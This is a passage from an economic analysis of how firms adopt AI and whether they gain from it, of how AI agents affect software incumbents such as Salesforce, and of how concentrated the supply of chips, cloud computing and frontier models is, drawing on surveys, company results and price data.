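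Surveys of executives find much higher adoption rates. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69 percent of firms used AI. The share was 78 percent in the United States, 71 percent in Britain, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia.

The choice of firms and how they are weighted can't explain most of the gap between the Census figure of 18 percent and the American executive survey's 78 percent, although Allen attributes most of it to them. The executive survey weights firms by employment, and 27 percent of its respondents come from firms with at least 250 employees, against 2 percent in the Census survey. But weighting the Census figure for the same winter by employment raises it only to 32 percent, which closes 14 of the 60 points.

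Differences between the questions probably explain more. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies, including text generation, visual content and robotics, and counted anyone who ticked at least one as a user. The Census question asks for a yes or no about the last two weeks. The respondents also differ. Yotzov and colleagues point out that Census respondents are often not executives and may not know what their firm uses, and about a tenth say they don't know. Executives may feel some pressure to sound up to date, and only about 10 percent of the firms in the Census sample replied during the winter, so neither survey is fully reliable.

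The Census survey is better for estimating how many firms use AI, and the executive survey is better for estimating how many people work at those firms. In both surveys, larger firms use AI more.

### How little most users do with it

Bonney and colleagues asked firms about their use of AI in 15 business functions. Of the firms using it, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent), and the least common were production, distribution and sourcing. Among firms whose employees used generative AI for their own tasks, 85 percent reported writing or editing and about half reported searching for information.

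Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks and replaced none. Among the firms where it had replaced some tasks, 71 percent said it had replaced just a few. When the bureau asked how AI had affected staff numbers over six months, 95.7 percent of firms reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for large and small firms.

Other surveys are consistent with this. The executives in the four-country survey personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and describe adoption as widespread but shallow, consisting mostly of subscriptions.

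Large firms should have a scale advantage once AI runs inside production and logistics systems, but AI subscriptions give them little of it. Few firms of any size use AI in those systems yet, so the survey results can't show that the advantage has disappeared.

### The firms that invested in earlier AI

The best-known evidence on who gains covers the years before generative AI. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024) used employees' résumés to estimate how many people with AI skills each American listed company employed from 2010 to 2018, and checked the results against job advertisements. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of how researchers measure AI use, lists this study among the main ones at the firm level.

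Companies that added more AI staff grew faster. Over the eight years, a company whose AI workforce grew by one standard deviation more than average gained roughly 20 percent more in sales, with similar percentage gains in employees and stock market value. Companies may hire more AI specialists because they are already successful, so Babina and colleagues also compared companies by the supply of AI graduates from the universities where they usually recruited. Those with easier access to these graduates also grew faster.

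Most of the growth came through new products, which the study measured with trademarks and patents. Sales per worker did not rise noticeably. The gains went mainly to companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Firooz and colleagues found a similar link between AI job ads and concentration for almost the same years.

There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to the present. A count of specialists, like job ads, misses firms that buy AI from a supplier. The "small" firms in the study are also listed companies, which may have hundreds of employees. The study shows that size helped when AI meant hiring data scientists to work on the company's own data, which a florist using a chatbot doesn't need to do.

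### AI use and market power

Babina and colleagues measured growth rather than market power, so their results do not conflict with the OECD's finding that firms adopting non-generative AI gained no significant market power. The OECD's finding is harder to reconcile with Adams and colleagues' finding that firms using AI to set prices raised their markups faster than others. But pricing is only one use of AI, and its effect could disappear in an average over all uses. The OECD's data may also have been too noisy to reveal a modest effect.

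The link the OECD found between AI patents and rising markups may exist because a company with a unique AI product can charge more for it. The link could also run the other way, since companies with rising markups have more money for research. Either way, it is evidence about companies that invent AI, and only weak evidence about retailers that use it.

The OECD's data on generative AI suggest opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for more capable ones. Both can occur in the same market if, for example, AI helps a capable ten-person consultancy compete with a large one but does nothing for a badly run small one. However, the data measure exposure to AI, and an exposed firm may not use it.

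### Recent gains by firm size

The strongest recent evidence suggests that larger firms are more likely to adopt AI and gain more from it. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, studied European firms from 2019 to 2024 and found that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4 percent without cutting jobs. The gains went mostly to medium and large firms, and firms that also spent on software, data and staff training benefited more. According to Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, 45 percent of the large firms used AI, compared with 24 percent of the small ones.

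Productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so Aldasoro and colleagues could not just compare users with non-users. They matched each European firm with American firms of similar size, sector and investment, and used the American firms' rate of AI use to predict the European firm's. The American rate does not depend on how well the European firm is managed. However, the method could not separate the effect of AI from any other change that helped the same kinds of firm on both continents, such as the pandemic, which benefited large software companies.

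*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reports that each additional AI device was associated with about 3 percent higher output per worker at small firms and about 4 percent at large ones. The small-firm result held up under every method the researchers tried, while the large-firm result lost significance under one. With only 109 large firms in that part of the study, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether small or large makers gain more. These firms sell AI products, so their gains may not carry over to firms that use AI in the office.

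Elsewhere, the average gain is hard to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity* (2026), which Iulia Siedschlag co-wrote, compared Irish firms that adopted AI between 2013 and 2024 with similar firms that had not, and found small gains that came late and soon faded. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that even among America's largest listed companies, those using AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. It suggests this may be partly because companies with less productive staff are more eager to try AI.

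In the four-country survey, 89 percent of executives said AI had not changed their firm's productivity over three years, and the average reported gain across all firms was 0.29 percent. If 69 percent of firms used AI and each gained 4 percent, the average would be nearly 3 percent, so either the European estimate is too high for these firms or many managers haven't noticed the gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze et al., 2026) reports the opposite gap in the United States, where measured gains lag behind what executives perceive. In Britain, executives at larger firms expect AI to raise productivity more than those at smaller firms do. These are forecasts, but the same panel has a good record of predicting its own firms' sales.

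### Whether a small user gains more than a large one

Evidence that large firms use AI more often is easily mistaken for evidence that they gain more from it. An invented market shows how the two can differ:

| | Large firms | Small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share using AI | 40 percent | 20 percent |
| Extra sales for each user | 2 percent | 5 percent |
| Average extra sales across the group | 0.8 percent | 1 percent |

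In this example, 40 percent of large firms and 20 percent of small ones use AI, but sales shift slightly towards the small firms. If the small firms that use AI gained only 3 percent, the average gain across all small firms would be 0.6 percent, and sales would shift towards large firms instead. The adoption rates are close to figures that the Census Bureau publishes every two weeks, but nobody has reliable figures for how much the users in each group gain. Allen also notes that adoption rates cannot show whether AI mostly benefits the largest firms or helps small ones compete.

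*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use in companies, predicts that early use will widen the differences between firms, because the first listed American companies to adopt it were larger and more highly valued than others. This seems reasonable for the first few years, but the prediction is based on who adopted first, and the study warns against equating rapid adoption with higher productivity.

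Breadth of use is a better clue to which firms gain from AI. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions and tasks reported better commercial performance. But firms that are doing well can afford more experiments, and Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to be using AI. This selection bias may also differ by firm size. Only about one small firm in four uses AI, so those that do may be unusually ambitious firms that would have grown faster than other small firms anyway.

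### Linking survey answers to sales

The Census Bureau could study which firms gain from AI by matching their survey replies to their sales in tax records. Its sample has about 1.2 million businesses, and it asks each one to reply every 12 weeks for a year, so the replies show roughly when a firm starts using AI. Economists could then compare that firm's sales over two or three years with those of firms that had not started using AI but were in the same industry and had the same size and earlier growth. They would need to keep firms that closed in the data, because leaving out small AI users that failed would make AI look better than it was.

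Tax records also cover firms that did not answer the survey, so the bureau could check whether those that did were growing unusually fast. Comparing the gains of large and small firms would be harder. About 117,000 businesses answered the winter questions on AI, and if 2.2 percent of them had at least 250 employees, that is only about 2,600 firms. The bureau would probably have to survey more large firms.

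A yes-or-no measure of adoption is also too crude, since it counts a bank that uses AI in every department the same as a bank where one lawyer uses it. *How Organizations Use AI* recommends linking suppliers' usage records to firms' output, which would help. Britain is closer to doing this because Yotzov and colleagues have already matched survey answers to company accounts, but their British panel leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees.

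Matching similar firms would still not remove the effect of ambition. To remove it, economists need some firms to get AI for reasons unrelated to their own plans. A maker of accounting software might add an AI assistant for half its customers, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Economists could then compare the growth of customers with and without the assistant. If the assistant increased growth more among small customers than among large ones, AI would be helping small firms more.

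Even that would not show whose customers they had won. If a bakery with AI grows 5 percent faster than the bakery next door, all its new customers may have come from that bakery and none from the supermarket chain down the road. Economists would therefore also have to compare towns or industries where many small firms got the assistant early with those where few did, and see whether the largest firms' share of sales fell more in the first group.

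## Software as a test of data, distribution and customer ties

Software comes closest to a natural test of whether cheap AI lets small firms take sales from large ones, because AI has cut the cost of writing programs more than almost any other cost. If cheaper skilled work is enough to bring down established firms, those in software should be among the first to lose customers.

### How far the cost of writing software has fallen

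Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version alone in a year. By 2026 it had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, and its users kept running into memory errors that another language, Rust, largely prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating the whole program in 11 days in May, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The AI bill was about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. At $300,000 per engineer, that would have cost $900,000, over five times the AI bill. The translation introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed.

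GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot assistant in about 14.5 weeks, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that GitHub could not have afforded a rewrite of this size before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) puts the AI bill at about $120,000 and Toub's time at three weeks, compared with a year or two for a whole team. Teammates reviewed the work and connected it to other programming languages, according to Jovanović (2026) in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, although headlines credited a single engineer. InfoQ (2026) reports in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* that GitHub made the change in 128 steps and kept releasing new versions throughout.

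Microsoft is one of the largest incumbents in the industry, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so neither case involves a small newcomer. Engineer's Codex also lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and explains that such projects suit AI agents because the old program serves as a specification, which lets the agents check whether the new one does the same thing. Bun's tests made more than a million checks on each type of computer. A founder with a new idea has no existing program to check against, and one who copies an established product can see its screens but not its tests or the rare cases it handles.

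The savings also went into quality, much as Sutton's model would predict. Bun now leaks less memory, and GitHub's software ran three to six times faster in GitHub's own tests. Sumner says Bun would never have spent a year of three engineers' time on the rewrite, so AI made the improvement affordable rather than reducing Bun's spending on programming.

### The fall in software shares and the rebound

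On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released 11 plug-ins for Claude Cowork, a tool that carries out office tasks, including one that reviewed contracts and sorted confidentiality agreements. Investors feared that such tools would make it pointless to subscribe to specialised software, known as software as a service (SaaS), as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*. Over the next few days Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost about 15 percent of its value and LegalZoom nearly 20 percent. DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe fell 7 to 11 percent, according to Goodman in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*.

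Later announcements set off more selling. On 23 February Anthropic offered to help companies modernise COBOL programs, which are written in a language from 1959 that many banks still rely on. Shares in IBM, whose mainframes run much of this code, fell 13 percent in a day, according to Natural20's *$1 Trillion Gone. Wall Street Has a Name For It*. By late June Salesforce shares were down about 43 percent since the start of the year and Adobe shares about 49 percent over twelve months (SUN MEDIA, *AI代理服務興起衝擊訂閱模式*, 2026).

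The recovery was just as abrupt. Salesforce shares rose 23 percent on 27 August, the day after the company published results that 鲍 calls unremarkable (*Salesforce大涨23%引爆SaaS反弹，华尔街重新押注传统软件*). That cut the stock's loss for the year to about 4 percent. By early September a fund that tracks software shares was at a record high, 45 percent above its February low (卜, *“SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人*). But gains were uneven. Okta, which checks the identity of people and programs logging in to a company's systems, was up 86 percent for the year. Monday.com, which sells tools for organising projects, was still down 35 percent, and Intuit, best known for tax software, was down 48 percent.

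A share price can fall this far even if no customers leave. In the simplest model, a company is worth its yearly profit divided by r − g, where r is the return investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow. If r is 9 percent and g is 5 percent, the company is worth 25 times its profit. If investors now expect growth of only 2 percent, it is worth 14.3 times its profit, or 43 percent less. A rise in expected growth has the opposite effect, so neither the sell-off nor the rebound is strong evidence of whether incumbents are safe.

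### What Salesforce and others reported

Salesforce sells the most widely used software for tracking customers. Its results for the quarters before and after the sell-off come from Salesforce (2025), Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) and 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026).

| | Quarter to October 2025 | Quarter to October 2026 |
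|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.3 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Growth over a year | 9 percent | 13 percent |
| Growth without Informatica | 9 percent | 8 to 9 percent |
| Revenue under contract for the next year | $29.4 billion | $33.6 billion |

Excluding Informatica, a data management company it bought in November 2025, Salesforce grew about as fast after the sell-off as before. That growth dipped to 6.4 percent in the quarter to July, and part of the later improvement may come from Fin, a customer service company that Salesforce finished buying for $3.6 billion in the autumn.

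In December Salesforce forecast growth of 8 to 10 percent for the following quarter, and its shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading (Wheatley 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*). Analysts had expected slightly more growth. Much of the slowdown arises because both years' figures will now include Informatica.

Revenue is a slow indicator of whether customers want to leave. Wheatley quotes Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as saying that the company has lengthened its contracts of every type. If customers sign for three years and the end dates are spread evenly, only about a quarter of them had a chance to leave between the sell-off and the end of October. The others would still be paying even if they had all decided to leave.

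Newcomers would probably hurt Salesforce first in sales to new customers, because a company choosing its first customer database has no old records to move. In late 2025 Salesforce was losing about 8 percent of its revenue a year through cancellations and reductions, according to a machine-written summary in MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). At that rate, it needs new business worth 17 percent of the previous year's revenue to grow 9 percent. Growth has held up so far, which suggests that newcomers have not taken much of this business.

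An incumbent can also lose revenue without losing customers or facing a new rival. Suppliers charge for most business software per user, or "seat". If a client paying $100 a month for each of 100 support staff uses AI to manage with 60, its supplier loses 40 percent of that revenue. Wheatley reports that Benioff calls the seats "durable", and Salesforce has been trying to replace any that disappear with sales of its own AI agents, Agentforce. By July, these brought in $1.5 billion a year, up 240 percent. But Faisal (2026) reports in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that the company stopped publishing that figure in December and instead gave the number of tasks its agents complete. Task counts can't show whether agents earn more than the lost seats did.

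Other established firms have more to worry about. Accenture, which sells consulting and IT work, cut its forecast in June and blamed AI for shrinking demand for traditional IT services. Its shares fell by nearly 20 percent in a day. Accenture's management was reporting lost business, which investors in Salesforce only feared. Airtable, which makes enhanced spreadsheet software, sold itself for $2.25 billion after investors had valued it at $11.7 billion in 2021. Its revenue was still growing about 20 percent a year, so the lower price reflected both fear that AI coding tools could copy the product and how inflated prices were in 2021.

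### What keeps customers, and how AI agents change it

The first thing that ties customers to their software is the records it holds. A sales team's contacts, past deals, complaints and contracts sit in one system, and everyone in the company expects to find them there. Henriques (2026) argues in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* that AI makes such a system more valuable, because an agent trying to close a sale still has to look up the customer, log the conversation and store the contract somewhere. Early figures fit this argument. Millward (2026) reports in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says 'Apps Are Not Dying'* that AI agents' calls into Salesforce's programs rose sixfold.

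But agents also make records easier to move. Suppose a company pays $600,000 a year for its customer system and could pay a newcomer $300,000. Converting the data and custom programs would cost $600,000, and retraining staff and checking for errors another $400,000. Over three years, staying would cost $1.8 million and switching $1.9 million, so the company stays. If AI cuts the conversion cost to $100,000, the total for switching falls to $1.4 million. The incumbent can still keep the customer by cutting its price 22 percent, to about $467,000 a year. So easier migration may at first lower markups and hardly change the incumbent's market share.

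The 13 percent fall in IBM's shares shows that investors take cheap migration seriously, but the threat is less immediate than the size of the fall suggests. Bun's agents could check their work against tests, but a bank that has run the same COBOL program for forty years may have few tests and nobody left who knows why the program treats certain accounts differently.

Integration is the second tie. A company's customer system exchanges information with its email, billing and marketing programs, and a company that replaces the system has to rebuild each link. AI agents probably weaken this tie more than any other, because they make the links cheaper to write and can work across programs as a person does, reading from one and typing into another. That removes some of the advantage of buying everything from one supplier.

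Salesforce has responded by connecting its system to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude, so that a salesperson can update records by talking to an assistant. The records stay in Salesforce, but the salesperson spends the day in another company's product and may care less which database is underneath. If so, Salesforce would keep its customers but find it harder to justify high prices.

Before a large company lets a supplier handle its customers' details, its security staff must approve the supplier, which can take months. AI might help a start-up fill in the forms, but it can't supply a record of several years without a breach. Agents seem to strengthen customers' ties to approved suppliers, since a program that can send emails and change contracts needs tighter limits than one that only displays them. Salesforce tells buyers that the permissions and controls they have already set up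 also apply to outside assistants. Demand for such limits also explains Okta's recovery. New products went from 5 to 30 percent of its bookings in one quarter, which one analyst attributed to companies securing their AI agents early.

The last tie is bundling, or selling several products together. A company that already pays for Microsoft's office programs can try Microsoft's AI agent without finding, approving and paying a new supplier. Now that code is easier to write, the owner of a bundle can also quickly add its own version of a newcomer's feature. Microsoft built an agent called Copilot Cowork and moved its core from one programming language to another while customers were using it (Jaloza 2026, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*). Salesforce has relied more on acquisitions. Besides Fin, it agreed in the autumn to buy Braze, which automates marketing, for about $5.6 billion, and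 Cresta, which automates customer service, for $2.7 billion.

| | How agents weaken it | How agents strengthen it | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in one system | Cheaper to convert and move | Agents need the records | Customers stay but pay less |
| Integration | Agents work across programs | Owners can limit or charge for access | Weaker |
| Security approval | Easier paperwork | Agents need tighter controls | Stronger |
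| Bundling | Less need for matching products | Owners can copy features faster | Stronger, with exceptions |

### Why coding tools changed hands and customer records did not

Coding tools are the main exception. GitHub began selling Copilot in 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft owned the site where programmers keep their code and one of the most popular editors for writing it, so it had data, distribution and a head start. Anthropic launched its rival, Claude Code, in May 2025. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion within six months and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the technology blog techntrek (2026). Cursor, a start-up with its own AI editor, also grew large enough for SpaceX to buy it.

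None of the four ties makes it very hard for a programmer to switch tools. The records are text files that any tool can open, and moving them takes no time. A programmer can compare Claude Code and Copilot on the same project in one afternoon, and can switch alone, whereas a sales team has to switch together. Employers must approve a tool before it can read their code, but many large companies had already approved Anthropic as a supplier.

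One newcomer's revenue does not measure its share of the market. AI coding tools barely existed before 2022, so Copilot could have kept growing while Claude Code overtook it. Still, the case shows that bundling alone may not protect an incumbent when a newcomer's product is plainly better and costs almost nothing to try.

The software example is less encouraging for small firms than it looks. Claude Code began as one engineer's side project, but at a company that makes some of the best AI models and had raised billions of dollars. Cursor lost its independence. Access to an unusually good model explains the success of both products better than cheap skilled work does.

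### AI developers as competitors of their own customers

Anthropic's legal plug-in alarmed software companies partly because some of them were its customers. Harvey and Legora sell law firms AI tools that run on models bought from AI developers. HackerNoon's *SaaSpocalypse Has Already Begun* describes them as renters whose landlord could displace them overnight.

A model developer has a strong incentive to compete with the start-ups that build on its model. Suppose a start-up charges a law firm $100 a month for each lawyer and pays the developer $30 of that to use the model, which costs the developer $15 to run. The developer earns $15 per lawyer. If it sold a similar tool directly for $40, it would earn $25 and the law firm would pay 60 percent less. The start-up could match that price only by keeping $10 for its own staff, sales and support. It would also still depend on the developer for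 the price and supply of the model.

But the start-up has some of the same protection as Salesforce. Its tool may already connect to the firm's documents and have passed the firm's security checks, and the start-up can buy models from several developers and use whichever is best. The plug-in that caused the panic was open source, so start-ups could copy anything useful in it. "Overnight" therefore overstates the danger, which is greatest for products that add little to the model, such as a page that sends a contract to Claude and displays the reply.

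An AI developer that enters a software market brings the new competition that people hope for from AI. But it is already one of the most valuable companies in the industry, like the supermarket chain that opens a bank. If it displaces Thomson Reuters in legal software and Salesforce in customer service, sales across the two markets go to fewer companies.

### Which industries resemble software

AI can do most of the work of producing software, which favours newcomers, but incumbents benefit because customers store their records in the product and build their routines around it. An industry where AI can do most of the production work and customers don't have these ties may be easier to enter than software.

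A translation client can send the next document to a different translator and lose only a list of preferred terms. Stock photography, copywriting and routine market research are similar. Accenture's traditional IT services may be too, since clients buy much of that work by the project. Salesforce's survival is therefore weak evidence that translation agencies will survive.

Bookkeeping is more like software, because a bookkeeper holds years of a client's records and most clients would rather not move them in the middle of a tax year. Tax preparation clients also fear an expensive mistake, but the fall in Intuit's shares suggests that investors don't expect that fear to protect the company for long.

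Incumbents in other industries have protection that cheaper code does not reduce. An airline needs aircraft, landing slots and a safety certificate. If office work and software make up 10 percent of a new airline's costs and AI halves the cost of both, its total costs fall by 5 percent, which is not enough to attract many entrants. Cement and electricity are similar, because most of the cost is in the plant.

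Licences can protect an incumbent even where AI could do most of the work. An AI system might check a listed company's accounts well, but only a registered audit firm can legally sign them off. Customers' trust also protects incumbents, though less formally. A newcomer can earn trust only as fast as customers see it perform. A family choosing a care home, for example, will look at how it has treated other residents over the years.

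These protections cover a firm's main business but not always everything it sells. A bank's licence protects its deposit business, but not the budgeting app that brings in young customers. Thomson Reuters owns legal databases that competitors can't easily rebuild, but it also sells contract-review tools that they can easily replicate. Newcomers are more likely to win customers for the unprotected products first, which may leave the incumbent with a smaller business that is harder to attack.

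## Whether the supply of advanced AI stays in a few hands

A start-up that takes contract-review business from Thomson Reuters probably pays Anthropic or OpenAI for the model inside its product. Those developers rent computers from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose data centres run largely on Nvidia chips. Because of this supply chain, some people expect AI use to spread widely while supply stays in a few hands. Thousands of firms could compete harder, but all of them would send part of their revenue to the same few suppliers. This prediction fits some stages of the chain much better than others.

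### Chips, data centres, models and applications

Küsters and Kullas (2026) reviewed each stage of supply in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. They concluded that computing power was the worst bottleneck. The table combines their figures for chips and data centres with later figures for models.

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Size |
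|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | 80 to 90 percent of chips for training AI, 2025 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 30, 20 and 13 percent of cloud computing, mid-2025 |
| Models, by sales | Anthropic, OpenAI | $17 billion and $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 |
| Models, by chatbot use | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | 61, 15 and 13 percent, December 2025 |
| Applications | Thousands of firms, from Salesforce to one-person start-ups | No reliable shares |

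Nvidia's share alone puts the HHI for chips at 0.64 or more. (Küsters and Kullas also give a share of 92 percent, but that figure seems to come from a report on graphics cards for PCs.) Rivals have to match Nvidia's software as well as its chips. Most AI researchers write their programs with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on Nvidia hardware, and moving to another chip means rewriting much of their code.

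Cloud computing is less concentrated, with an HHI between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on how the rest of the market is split among smaller firms. The often-quoted combined share of about 75 percent for the three leaders dates from 2023. Both figures cover all cloud computing, including hosting for ordinary websites, so neither measures who owns the computers that run AI.

### Why frontier models resemble a spending race

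Training a model costs the same whether a thousand or a hundred million people use it. Many customers will pay for the best model and can easily switch suppliers, so a developer that stops spending on better models soon loses them. This resembles the markets John Sutton described, where firms compete by spending more on quality and only a few can survive.

A simple bound shows how few. Let G be the yearly gross profit of all developers together, meaning their sales minus the cost of running the models for customers. Let F be what one developer must spend each year to stay at the frontier, on training, experiments and researchers. If N developers all cover that spending, their gross profits must add up to at least N × F, so:

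N ≤ G/F

If G is $100 billion and F is $20 billion, for example, at most five developers can last.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Together, these figures imply that OpenAI's costs were about $20.9 billion, apparently before pay in shares.

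No published figure separates the cost of serving customers from the cost of training. The technology research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, or 58 percent of revenue, but that figure covers both. The table therefore uses three assumptions about the split. G is the two companies' combined gross profit, and F is Anthropic's spending on everything except serving customers. Quarterly figures give the same ratio as yearly ones.

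| Cost of serving, as a share of revenue | G | F | G/F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $21.6 billion | $14.1 billion | 1.5 |
| 40 percent | $16.2 billion | $10.7 billion | 1.5 |
| 58 percent | $11.3 billion | $7.6 billion | 1.5 |

The missing figure hardly matters, because a higher serving cost lowers both G and F. Anthropic's expenses included $2 billion to match its employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the estimate rises to between 1.8 and 2 developers. At OpenAI's rate of spending, it is about 1. So the two companies' sales could support one or two frontier developers, fewer than now exist.

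The other developers survive partly because G leaves out their sales and partly because their models are funded from other sources. Investors have covered OpenAI's losses so far. Google can fund its models from search advertising for as long as its shareholders allow, whatever the models earn. The bound therefore constrains independent developers most. If investors lose patience, the survivors are likely to include companies that already dominate another market.

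Growth could make room for more developers. The two companies' combined revenue rose 48 percent in one quarter. Four quarters like that with no rise in F would lift G/F to about 7. But F is rising too. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be $90 billion a year, compared with the $70 billion a year it now spends on everything. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments for computing. Some of this capacity will serve customers, so its cost belongs in G's costs instead of F. But a developer that signs such contracts expects a much larger market and plans to outspend its rivals. If all developers do the same, F grows with G and the number of survivors stays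 about the same.

### Falling prices and changing leaders

A few firms don't yet appear to have closed off the market for models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. Eight developers now have a model on that list, compared with two developers three years earlier, and a model usually stays there for only a few months. The number of language models on sale rose from 22 in January 2024 to 453 in April 2026.

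The count of eight can include developers that are not at the frontier in the usual sense, because a cheap model of middling ability can make the list if no better model costs as little. The count is therefore good evidence that buyers of ordinary AI have a choice, but weaker evidence about the most capable systems.

The leader in sales has also changed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was 70 percent higher than OpenAI's. But a new leader doesn't necessarily make a market less concentrated, as Amazon's rise in bookselling showed.

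The drop of nearly 80 percent in the OECD's price index extended to every use it tracked, including coding. Cheaper computing alone could explain a drop that large, even if suppliers kept the same margin or a bigger one. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of rivalry. Price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million while its computing was getting more expensive. Its operating margin, before share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19 to 15 percent.

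Lower prices don't always mean lower bills. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and an AI agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it plans, tries things and checks them. If the price per token falls by 80 percent and an agent uses 20 times as many, the customer pays four times as much. A finished job may be worth the higher bill, but some customers have doubts. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent.

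### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't raise the price later or cut off access. If open-weight models stay nearly as good as the best models, the owners of the best models can't charge much more for theirs.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

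The lag is longer on other measures. The research group Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. It put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October, according to its *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts that lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

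Public tests may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar tasks.

For a competitor in invoicing software, a lag of three or even eight months is a small handicap. Judging by prices, customers seem to agree. Willison (2026) points out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. A firm that uses 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month would pay $400 for Kimi and $800 for Opus, so Opus has to be worth another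 $400 a month to it. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, raises the possibility that cheap open-weight models will turn AI into a commodity and squeeze the leading developers' margins.

Open weights weaken the hold that developers like Anthropic have on their customers, but they leave the positions of suppliers like Amazon and Nvidia unchanged or stronger. A downloaded model still has to run on expensive chips, and most firms would rent those from a cloud provider. This is probably part of why the best American open-weight model comes from the largest cloud firm.

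### Who owns the computers, and the developers

The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. That is about six times what Anthropic and OpenAI would earn in a year at their third-quarter rate. Electricity is also scarce. One of Anthropic's contracts with Amazon is for up to five gigawatts of capacity, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which by the OECD's conversion is as much power as four million American homes use. A newcomer with $100 million can't get a grid connection of that size.

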